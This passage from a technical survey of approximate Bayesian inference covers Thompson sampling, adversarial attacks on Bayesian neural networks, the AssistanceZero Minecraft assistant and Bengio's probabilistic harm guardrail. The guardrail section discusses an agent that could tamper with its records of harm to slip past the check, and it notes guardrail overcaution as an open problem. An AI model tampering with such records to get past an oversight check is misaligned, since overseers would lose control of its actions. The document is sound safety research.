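Even a posterior that is much too wide may be acceptable if it narrows as data arrive. For linear bandits, researchers often widen the posterior on purpose. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* by raising the likelihood to a power proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of features. Their bound on regret is then of order d^(3/2)·√T·log T, whereas without the widening it grows exponentially with d because optimistic draws become too rare. With 20 features, a power of 1/d makes the standard deviation about 4.5 times as large, which is the same widening that increased regret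 in the two-armed simulation.

Some recent guarantees cover learned models. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, train a generative model on earlier tasks, have it fill in the outcomes the agent hasn't seen, and choose the action that looks best in the completed data. Their regret bound depends on the model only through its prediction loss, which developers can measure before deployment.

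Oliveira analyses models such as neural networks that are retrained at each step from a new random starting point, which provides the exploration. Regret is sublinear if there are finitely many actions, the model can represent the true function and some further conditions hold. In a small test with 41 actions and 300 steps, most of the ten runs returned to the best action repeatedly, but some rarely or never tried it.

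### When outcomes can correct the error

Repeated choice corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates, because an agent tries the actions it overestimates and sees the results, but may never try the ones it underestimates.

Suppose the same hypothesis about the thousand gambles stays true from step to step. Taking a gamble once has an expected return 9.5 lower than the safe action. But the result shows whether that gamble is the bad one, so the agent can then earn 1 per step instead of 0.5. The extra 0.5 per step makes up for the expected loss within 20 further steps. Choosing a gamble because of a sampling error is therefore a serious mistake in a single choice but worthwhile over a long series, provided the agent can absorb a loss of 10,000.

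To correct underestimates, the agent has to keep trying actions that look bad, which becomes impractical when there are very many actions. At a rate of 1/t, forced exploration makes only about 14 random choices in the first million steps. An agent with a million unrelated arms would need about e^(1,000,000) steps to make a million random choices. At a rate of 1/√t it would need 2.5 × 10^11 steps, but it would make many more random choices than at 1/t over the same number of steps. The results for linear bandits avoid this problem because the reward from one action is also informative about others with similar features.

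Forced exploration also requires the agent to try every arm repeatedly, including any that could do irreversible damage. An agent that makes only one choice, and cannot undo it, learns that it overestimated an arm only after the loss, when it has no later choices to improve.

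## Searching for inputs that fool Bayesian neural networks

The agents above compared actions using posteriors simple enough to write down. Neural networks have far more unknowns, and researchers test approximate inference on them by searching for images that the networks misclassify.

Training an ordinary neural network adjusts a single set of numerical weights to fit the data. In a *Bayesian neural network*, the weights are unknown, so its designers choose a prior for them and update it on the training data. The prediction for an image is the average of the predictions from every possible set of weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. This average is a posterior mean, with sets of weights as the hypotheses and the image in place of the action.

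An *adversarial example* is an input that has been altered, often very slightly, so that a network misclassifies it. An optimizer adjusts the pixels step by step in the direction that increases the network's error, usually keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only go up or down by the maximum allowed, there would be about 10^236 altered versions, so this is a strong search for errors in the approximate posterior average that a Bayesian neural network uses as its prediction.

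### Sampling the weights

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) is the most accurate practical method of inference for these networks. It treats each set of weights as a position on a landscape that is low where the posterior density is high. It gives an imaginary ball a random push, simulates its path for a while, and proposes the position the ball reaches as the next sample. As *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains, an accept-or-reject step then corrects for errors in the simulation. This step needs only the ratio of two posterior densities, so the long sum in Bayes' rule cancels.

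HMC samples approach the exact posterior as the run gets longer, and researchers often call the method the gold standard. But it is slow, and Feng, Rudner and colleagues put its practical limit at networks with a few hundred thousand weights in *Attacking Bayes* (2024).

Larger networks need methods that take less computation, such as mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. Another is *Monte Carlo dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each prediction and averages the results. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) describes dropout as a form of variational inference in which random on-off variables multiply the weights.

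If researchers give Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and a method that needs less compute the same prior and data, any difference between their predictions comes from how they approximate the posterior. A failure that persists under HMC is more likely to be model error.

### When exact inference would be enough

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

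- Every network in the posterior classifies the training images correctly with probability 1, and still does so after any transformation that leaves the right label unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways.
- The networks disagree enough about all other images, except those very close to the training images or their transformed versions, that the averaged prediction is not confident.

The measure of disagreement is the expected information gain about the weights from learning an image's label, the same quantity that experimenters use to rank designs.

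For the proof, suppose there are two classes and a prediction counts as confident if it gives one of them a probability above 0.9. At each training image, the averaged prediction gives the right class probability 1. Since the output changes continuously with the image, this probability stays above 0.9 in a small neighbourhood of the training image. Outside these neighbourhoods, the second condition limits both classes to a probability of at most 0.9. Every confident prediction is therefore for an image inside one of the neighbourhoods, where the prediction is correct.

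The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Gal and Smith say they have not proved that any such network exists. In some architectures, uncertainty rises too slowly with distance from the data. It is also hard to list the transformations that leave a real image's label unchanged, and a network that is not invariant to all of them may be unsure about valid images. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, add that it is unclear how to check the conditions in practice.

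Both conditions describe the exact posterior, so whether they hold depends on the prior and the architecture. Exact inference does not make a badly chosen network safe. Even if the network is well chosen, approximate inference can remove the disagreement that would have made it safe.

### Attacks on HMC and holes in dropout

To get close to the ideal case, Gal and Smith generated 5,000 images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a distribution they knew exactly. They trained an HMC network and an ordinary network on such images, then attacked both. As a control, they added random noise of the same size as the attacks' changes.

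| Network | Perturbation size | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% |

The attack on the HMC network did little better than noise, although noise changed many more of the HMC network's labels than the ordinary network's. At the larger perturbation size, the average entropy of the attacked predictions was 0.59 for HMC and 0.03 for the ordinary network, so the ordinary network was almost certain of its wrong answers.

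Gal and Smith compared dropout with HMC on the original MNIST digits by measuring the uncertainty of both methods across a grid of generated images, including many that look nothing like digits. The two measures were correlated, but dropout did worse because it had "holes", regions far from the training data where its uncertainty was almost zero and HMC's was higher. A search that used only the network's confidence could find these holes. In a small test, about three quarters of the meaningless images produced by the search had a predicted probability above 0.9 for some digit.

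The holes resemble the errors a variational approximation makes when it misses hypotheses. HMC's samples include networks that disagree about the images in these holes, while dropout's samples all agree. Averaging several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes. It also reduced the success rate of an ordinary attack from 37% to 26% at one perturbation size and from 91% to 79% at a larger one.

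### Why averaging might cancel an attack

Bortolussi and colleagues give a different reason to expect robustness. Suppose that all real images lie in a flat subspace of the space of possible images, for instance because some pixels are always black. The training data then don't show what happens when those pixels change. An ordinary network's output may still depend strongly on them, which an attack can exploit. But for every network whose output rises in a direction that leaves the subspace, another network fits the data equally well and has an output that falls in that direction. If the posterior weights the two equally, their slopes cancel in the average.

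The proof is for networks with infinitely many units and independent normal priors, which behave like Gaussian processes. The posterior mean at an input x is a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training inputs xᵢ. In a fully connected network, K depends only on the products x·x, x·xᵢ and xᵢ·xᵢ. If x is in the subspace containing the training inputs and we add a small vector v perpendicular to that subspace, x·xᵢ does not change because v·xᵢ = 0, and x·x grows only by v·v, which is negligible. The posterior mean therefore has zero slope in the direction of v.

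The cancellation requires the exact average, as a linear example shows. Suppose an output is the weighted sum of 784 inputs, of which 500 are always zero in the data, and each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/28. The posterior for the 500 unused weights equals the prior. An attacker may change each unused input by up to 0.3 in either direction:

- The exact posterior mean of the output does not change at all.
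- The output of a single network drawn from the posterior can rise by about 4.3.
- The average output of 100 such networks can rise by about 0.43.

The last figure is an overestimate in the sense used for actions, because the search fitted the inputs to the sampling error in an average of 100 draws. For comparison, setting the other 284 inputs to 1 would give an output with a prior standard deviation of 0.6.

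The theorem has other limits, most of which Bortolussi and colleagues state. Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, and real networks have finitely many units. The result covers only attacks that follow the slope of the average, and a larger step can still change the output through x·x. The theorem also doesn't protect against changes within the subspace.

In a small regression problem whose data lay on a line, they measured the slope perpendicular to the line. For networks with 512 hidden units, the slope averaged between 0.013 and 0.048 with HMC, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 with ordinary training. They also reported strong robustness on images. In one test on MNIST, attacks failed on 86% of images for an HMC network, 51% for a variational one and 33% for an ordinary one.

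### Repeating the tests with stronger attacks

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the search is weak. Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several claims of robustness and found mistakes that weakened the attacks. One mistake was applying softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, to numbers that were already probabilities. This makes the probabilities more nearly equal and weakens the gradient the optimizer follows.

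Feng and colleagues also found numerical overflow that set many slopes to zero in the code behind Bortolussi and colleagues' image experiments and an earlier paper by the same group. After the corrections, accuracy under a strong attack fell from the published 97.0% to 2.19% for HMC and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference. Feng and colleagues did not dispute the theorem.

Another mistake was to attack the average loss of the sampled networks instead of the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose one network assigns probability 0.01 to the correct class and another assigns it 0.8. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a small reduction in the first network's probability raises the average loss 80 times as much as an equal reduction in the second's. Both reductions change the averaged prediction equally. The search is therefore directed mainly at a network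 that already misclassifies the input.

Feng and colleagues also found errors in a 2018 paper by Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal, which had reported that dropout uncertainty could help detect photographs of cats and dogs that had been altered to fool the network. With the errors fixed, detection was no better than chance.

They did not rerun Gal and Smith's HMC experiment, but their advice on attacks applies to it. Gal and Smith's attack drew one new network for each step, so over many steps it came closer to attacking the average loss than the averaged prediction. The reported 14% and 32% may therefore understate what a better search could achieve.

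In their own tests, Feng and colleagues attacked the averaged prediction, using ten posterior samples at each step. The table shows the results on MNIST for a small image network, with a perturbation size of 0.3.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 0.57% | 60.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 0.52% | 27.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99.21% | 0.64% | 20.3 |
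| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 0.60% | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 1.10% | not tested |

(Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights.)

The detection score measures how well uncertainty identifies attacked images. The test set is half clean and half attacked, and the attack also tries to make the network look certain. The tester rejects the most uncertain images first, and the score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network is right on all clean images and wrong on all attacked ones, perfect detection scores 87.5, random rejection 50 and the worst possible detection 12.5.

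On MNIST, HMC did somewhat better than random rejection, while the methods that need less compute mostly rejected the clean images. On a similar set of clothing images, HMC scored 41.3, worse than random but better than the other methods, which scored 24 to 29. Under attack, its accuracy on the clothing images fell from 92.3% to 6.7%, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary network. Feng and colleagues also varied the perturbation size and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller sizes.

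### Separating model error from approximation error

If the HMC samples represent the posterior well, the exact posterior average would also misclassify the attacked digits. The loss of accuracy would then be mostly model error, and the gap in detection would be mostly approximation error, because an approximation that leaves out networks that disagree underestimates uncertainty.

The experiment only partly supports this reading, because the HMC run was short and its samples may not approximate the exact posterior closely. According to the appendix, the run used 10,000 training images and a network with about 100,000 weights, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. The appendix gives an accuracy of about 96%, while the main results give 99.26%, so the two figures may come from different runs.

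Sampling error could also contribute to the loss of accuracy. With 100 independent draws, 2^784 images and values between 0 and 1, the earlier bound on the average overestimate is about 1.65. This is more than the whole range, so the bound doesn't rule out that the search exploited the particular draws. Testing the attacked images on a new, independent set of HMC samples would show whether it did.

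The methods compared on detection scores did not all use the same prior. On MNIST, the prior variance was 1 for mean-field inference and 1,000,000 for function-space inference. These differences, or the smaller training set for HMC, may explain part of the gap in scores.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 strengthen the case for model error. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked linear regressions whose posteriors have an exact formula. One regression predicts house prices in California, and the attack aimed to move every predicted mean to twice the average price. A perturbation of size 0.5 reduced the typical distance from this target from 2.27 to 0.025. Because the posterior was exact, the false predictions came from the model, which assumes its inputs are unaltered.

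*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses HMC sampling to compare an ordinary posterior with one trained for robustness. On an abalone dataset, the ordinary posterior had lower loss on clean data (1.159 against 1.173) but higher loss on perturbed data (1.254 against 1.218). These differences were small, but the ordinary posterior was also less robust on the other two datasets.

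The prior also matters. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tests several priors on a breast cancer dataset by applying a simple attack to 100 posterior samples for each. The usual normal prior leads to the highest proportion of unsafe outcomes.

A more direct test is to keep the inference method fixed and change the model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) adds a probability distribution over the ways an attacker might alter an input. The standard and extended networks were all trained with variational inference. Under a strong attack on MNIST, the standard network's accuracy fell from 96% to 6%, while that of a network trained against a mixture of modelled attacks fell from 97% to 70%. Variational inference alone therefore cannot explain most of the standard network's failure. The extended network's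 remaining loss of accuracy could come from error in the model or in the approximate inference.

### From images to actions

An attacker with full access to a network can optimize directly against its averaged prediction, just as an agent can optimize against its own value estimates. But an attack on an image assumes that the correct label stays the same, whereas a real change to an action also changes its value.

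Arce and colleagues come closest to studying a choice among actions in an example about wine. A winery reports 11 chemical measurements to a rating agency, which uses a small Bayesian neural network to estimate the wine's value. The researchers sampled the network's posterior with a self-tuning version of HMC. Honest measurements gave an expected value of about 1.4, and a search over slightly false ones raised it to 3. The wine itself hasn't changed, so the agency now overvalues it. But if the winery had actually made a wine with those false measurements, it might have been worth 3, and the search would have found an improvement. Nobody made that wine, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network's estimate for it was wrong.

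In this example, an attack designed against a different architecture worked almost as well, so it probably relied on patterns that both networks had learned from the data, not on accidents of the sampling.

Image tests also count every wrong answer, while an agent that maximizes estimated value selects only for errors that make an action look better. But an attacker usually has to stay close to the original image to avoid notice. An agent may have no such limit and can search regions where it has little data, such as those where Gal and Smith found holes.

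In such a region, the networks in an accurate posterior sample may make different predictions about whether an action will succeed. If an approximation that uses less compute keeps only the networks that predict success, the agent will overestimate the action's chance of success, as it does in the variational examples when the approximation misses hypotheses.

Measuring such errors in a real network would require searching for the best action under the fast approximation, then evaluating the action it selects with a long HMC run on the same prior and data. Gal and Smith's comparison of dropout with HMC on the same images comes closest, but it compares uncertainty, not the values of actions.

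## An assistant that plans against a learned belief about its user's goal

A planning assistant acts on its own predictions, unlike an image classifier. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained one to help people build houses in Minecraft. A neural network predicts which house the user wants, and a tree search looks for the actions that would earn the most reward under that prediction.

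The setting is an *assistance game*, in which a user and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on a goal θ only the user knows. The assistant has a prior over goals and learns more by watching the user. Its reward depends on the true goal, not on the user's approval, so it gains nothing by merely looking helpful.

Suppose the user in state s takes action a with probability π(a | s, θ). After a history h of states and actions, the exact posterior is

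p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) · π(a₁ | s₁, θ) · … · π(a_t | s_t, θ),

where a₁, …, a_t are the user's actions. The model of the user therefore serves as the likelihood. The assistant's own actions don't appear, because it chooses them from h alone and they carry no further information about θ.

### The building task

The Minecraft world in these experiments is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal is a house from a collection of houses that people built for an earlier project. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, although only a small share are valid at any moment.

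The reward is the reduction in edit distance, the smallest number of place and break actions needed to turn the current grid into the goal. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one −1. The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would penalize progress, and an appendix gives 0 instead of −1 for putting the wrong type of block where the house needs one. Either way, the distance is a sum over locations, so the reward is too.

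### How the search uses the belief

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules. An assistant can't simulate the future in the same way, since both the reward and the user's next action depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs, or "heads":

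- a policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- a value head estimates the total future reward;
- a goal head gives, at each location, a probability for each block type in the finished house;
- a user head gives a probability for each action the user might take next.

To choose an action, the assistant runs a number of simulations. Each one works as follows:

1. Pick an assistant action, favoring those with high estimated value and those that the policy head recommends but the search has rarely tried.
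2. Draw a user action from the user head.
3. Work out the new grid and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that is new to the search tree, run the network on it, and use its value estimate to update the actions that led there.

The assistant then favors the actions that the search tried most often. In step 3, the estimated reward is

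R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, a_user, a_assistant; θ) · p̂(θ | h′),

where p̂ is the learned belief and h′ is the history after both actions. The sum has more than 10^400 terms, but because the reward adds up over locations, the assistant only has to average over ten block types at each location that changed. If the goal head gives brick a probability of 0.7 at some location, placing a brick there has an estimated reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

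### Results with simulated and real users

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. The simulated user imitated recordings of people, and the houses were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | User's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
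|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn both to predict the goal and to act on that prediction from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

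In a study, 16 participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

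These results show that the learned belief is good enough to be useful, but they don't measure its accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues report neither the calibration of the goal head nor the gap between predicted and actual reward. They used 100 simulations per action in training and only 20 in evaluation, about as many as could run in real time. Removing the search at test time made no difference, probably because the policy head had already learned to copy it. They didn't test what happens with far more search.

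Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because the simulator knows the true goal. Researchers could compare the predicted and actual reward with 20, 100 and 1,000 simulations per action. If the houses come from the assistant's prior and the simulated user matches the assistant's likelihood, the average gap equals the average overestimate, so researchers wouldn't have to compute the exact posterior. This follows from the same argument that showed expected disappointment is zero when the assistant uses exact posterior means.

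### A separate belief for each location

The goal head treats the block types at different locations as independent, but in real houses they are correlated, since a wall is usually made of one material.

Ignoring correlations between locations doesn't change the expected reward for a fixed set of blocks. Suppose two locations are either both brick or both empty in the finished house, with equal probability. Placing bricks at both earns 2 or −2, so the average is 0. A factored belief treats the locations as independent, each with a 1/2 probability of being brick. The possible rewards are then 2, 0 and −2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average is still 0. If the assistant instead earned a reward of 1 only for getting both locations right, the factored belief would give an expected reward of 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2.

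Even when rewards add up, lost correlations can matter if the assistant plans to learn something before it acts. Suppose that it updates the factored belief by Bayes' rule and considers two plans:

- **Watch the user finish one location, then decide about the other.** This is really worth 0.5, because half the time the assistant will know that a brick belongs there. Under the factored belief, the first location says nothing about the second, so the plan seems worthless. The assistant would prefer another job worth 0.3 and lose 0.2.
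- **Wait until the user has revealed both locations, with time left to place one brick.** This is also worth 0.5. The factored belief gives a probability of 3/4 that at least one location needs a brick, so the plan seems to be worth 0.75. The assistant would prefer it to a job worth 0.6, overestimating its value by 0.25 and losing 0.1.

The probabilities for each location are exactly right in both cases. In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier (2013) describe a faulty machine that stamps two parts. The faults are strongly correlated, but ignoring the correlation does no harm if later decisions treat the parts separately. They note that in other problems, ignoring a tiny correlation can lead to very bad decisions.

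AssistanceZero can avoid these mistakes because it runs the network again on each imagined history instead of updating the factored belief by Bayes' rule. An imagined brick at one location can therefore change the prediction at the other. If the goal and user heads were exact at every history, factoring the belief wouldn't reduce the assistant's performance in this game.

A trained network's predictions may not be consistent over time. In exact Bayesian updating, the average of an agent's possible future beliefs equals its current belief. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to show that free information can't make the best available action worse on average. Suppose the goal head now gives brick a probability of 0.5 at some location. The user is equally likely to take either of two actions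 next, one of which would raise the prediction to 0.9 while the other would leave it at 0.5. The average future belief is then 0.7 instead of 0.5. If a correct brick scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, placing a brick is worth 0 now but seems worth 0.4 on average after waiting, even if the assistant would place it whatever the user did. A search could exploit this error by delaying.

AssistanceZero removes one source of this error by scoring the assistant's own block with the belief from before the user's imagined action. Laidlaw and colleagues did this to reduce random variation between simulations. The inconsistency can still affect later steps of the plan.

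A factored belief may still be better than a joint belief that includes too few hypotheses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested both in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant inferred a user's food preferences. One version tracked six complete sets of preferences, and the other tracked a separate probability for each preference. Without example users to learn from, the joint version satisfied 33–36% of preferences and the factored version 49–52%. With examples, the joint version improved to 48–50% and the factored version to 56–59%. A language model proposed and scored the hypotheses, so these differences may come from model error as well as calculation error.

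### Training on the histories that search reaches

Search can lead an agent into situations that its learned belief was rarely trained on. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They trained a network to predict a player's hand one card at a time, which preserves the correlations between cards. Out of a maximum score of 25, the policy averaged 24.08 without search, 24.52 with search on exact beliefs and 24.48 with search on learned beliefs. Search on learned beliefs took less than a quarter of the time that search on exact beliefs did.

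The learned version scored slightly lower, at 24.42, when it simulated each game to the end instead of stopping after 16 steps. The belief network also failed to produce enough legal hands in 0.1% of games, compared with 0.0083% with the shorter simulations. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer simulations led to situations that were rare in training, and suggest retraining the belief network on data from the search.

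AssistanceZero does this throughout training. In each of 500 rounds, the current network and search play 64 steps in each of 256 simulated games. The simulator records the true goal, and the goal head learns to give it a high probability. This training minimizes the average KL divergence from the exact posterior to the learned belief, which heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to a goal that turns up in the data.

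Suppose the goal head is too confident that a roof is brick when the walls are half finished. The search will favor placing bricks there, the true goal will often have a different roof, and the next round of training will reduce the error. A fixed set of recordings of people building alone might contain no history in which an assistant had built the wrong roof. The new data change which histories the network trains on, but not the correct posterior at any given history, because the assistant's choices carry no information about the goal.

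In Hanabi, the score fell to 24.34 when both players searched, because the belief network assumed that the partner was still following the original policy. A player infers their own hand partly from the partner's choices, so the correct posterior changes when the partner's policy changes, and retraining has to account for this too.

Frequent retraining has drawbacks too. AssistanceZero's goal head tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, though both figures have a margin of error of about 5 points.

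As in bandit problems, retraining corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates, so AssistanceZero adds random noise to its action choices. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) prove that learning a model iteratively can produce a nearly optimal policy even if no available model is exactly right. Their guarantee requires a model that fits the training data well and a good distribution of situations to explore.

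More simulated games can't correct a wrong model of the user, because the same model generates the training data. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how serious a wrong model can be even when a robot updates exactly over just two goals. In its example, two blocks are already stacked, and the user adds one block before the robot adds another. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side, while goal B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the user ignores it and picks at random among the placements that fit the goal.

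Suppose the user wants structure A, to which the robot gives a prior probability of 1/4. If the user places a block at the side, the probability of A rises only to 0.4, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the user places a block on top, the robot infers B and completes it with a block at the side, so neither move gets the user A. A robot that expected the user to choose an informative action would take the side block as a signal for A and build A.

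In the Minecraft study, the assistant's user model is built on part of the same assumption as the first robot. The model learned from recordings of people, half of whom were working with a helper, but its search algorithm plans as if the assistant will do nothing.

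## A guardrail that rejects actions by their estimated probability of harm

AssistanceZero uses its learned belief to choose actions. A belief can also be used to check actions that another system proposes. A *guardrail* of this kind estimates the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Yoshua Bengio proposed a guardrail based on a posterior over theories of the world. The theories are computer programs of any length, and each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. The guardrail rejects an action if any theory that remains plausible given the data predicts major harm, such as human deaths. The correct theory should be among the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts major harm, the correct one doesn't either.

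### The average theory and the most pessimistic one

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the plausible theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' estimates of the probability of harm works badly if that member is in the minority, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an action's probability of causing harm is 0.001 under the first, 0.01 under the second and 0.5 under the third. The posterior-weighted average is about 0.054. If the limit is 0.1, a guardrail that uses this average allows the action, while one that uses the most pessimistic theory's estimate rejects it.

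The average is the exact posterior probability of harm, so the earlier result for posterior means applies. If the agent chooses using only the guardrail's data and unrelated random numbers, the actions that pass have an average harm probability of at most 0.1, no matter how hard the agent searches. But this is an average over theories, and if the third theory is true, the action above causes harm half the time. An agent that knew the third theory was true could also search for actions that are dangerous only under that theory. The pessimistic rule protects against this as long as the true theory is among those it considers.

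### Two bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues prove two theorems based on the pessimistic rule. Both assume that there are countably many theories, that the true theory τ* has a positive prior probability, and that each theory assigns every action a probability of harm. Here w(τ) is the posterior probability of theory τ, and r(τ) is the probability of harm that τ assigns to the proposed action.

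The first theorem is for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution, with no two theories predicting the same distribution. As data accumulate, w(τ*) approaches 1, so from some point on the true theory is the most probable one. Let τ′ be the theory with the highest product w(τ)·r(τ). Then

w(τ*)·r(τ′) ≥ w(τ′)·r(τ′) ≥ w(τ*)·r(τ*).

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior probability, and the right one holds because τ′ has the highest product. Dividing by w(τ*) gives r(τ*) ≤ r(τ′), so the true probability of harm is no higher than the one τ′ predicts. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed for this bound to hold.

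The second theorem covers the usual case, where an agent's observations depend on its earlier actions and so aren't independent. Bengio and colleagues prove that 1/w(τ*), the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability, never rises on average from one observation to the next. They compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a stock has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting price, since otherwise buying it and waiting for that price would be profitable on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability.

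The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

r(τ*) ≤ the highest r(τ) among the theories kept,

at every step and for every action. In the example above, α = 0.05 keeps all three theories and gives a bound of 0.5. Raising α to 0.2 drops the third theory, and the highest remaining estimate is 0.01.

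The condition can require a very small α. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior probability is about 8 × 10^−31, and for δ = 0.05, α must be below 4 × 10^−32. The guardrail must therefore consider extremely improbable theories, any one of which can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

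Keeping unlikely theories helps when the agent could tamper with the records of harm. Suppose one theory is about actual harm and another is about recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no evidence can favor either. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

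### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each 0 or 1, which the agent knows. The ten feature weights are also 0 or 1, but the agent doesn't know them. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible sets of weights as equally likely. An arm's mean reward is the number of features for which both the feature and its weight are 1, and individual rewards vary around this mean with a standard deviation of 1. The agent updates on every reward and chooses arms at random, favoring those with higher posterior mean rewards.

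If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The threshold is about 4, the average of the best arm's mean reward over many random bandits. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several harm limits:

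| Probability of harm used by the guardrail | Low harm limit | Harm limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under the true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no deaths | Many deaths |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths | Many deaths, and usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Highest among the theories kept, α near 0 | Few deaths, little reward | Few deaths, little reward |
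| Highest among the theories kept, α near 1 | Frequent deaths | Deaths early enough to reduce the reward |
| Under the theory with the highest product w·r | Similar to α near 0 | Similar to α near 0 |

Intermediate values of α gave results close to those of averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even the guardrail that used the true probability of harm allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because the risk accumulates over steps. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would die in 93% of episodes.

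Each set of weights has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the second theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. At larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was still at least as high as the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms, but an agent that seeks high rewards favors the dangerous ones.

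Bengio notes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that these simulations use toy settings where the Bayesian calculations can be exact. With only 1,024 theories, a computer can update every one after each reward. The prior was also correct, because the simulation drew the true weights from it. The deaths therefore came from the harm limits and the rules for combining theories, and the experiment doesn't test the effect of errors in an approximate posterior.

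### When the true theory is missing from the prior

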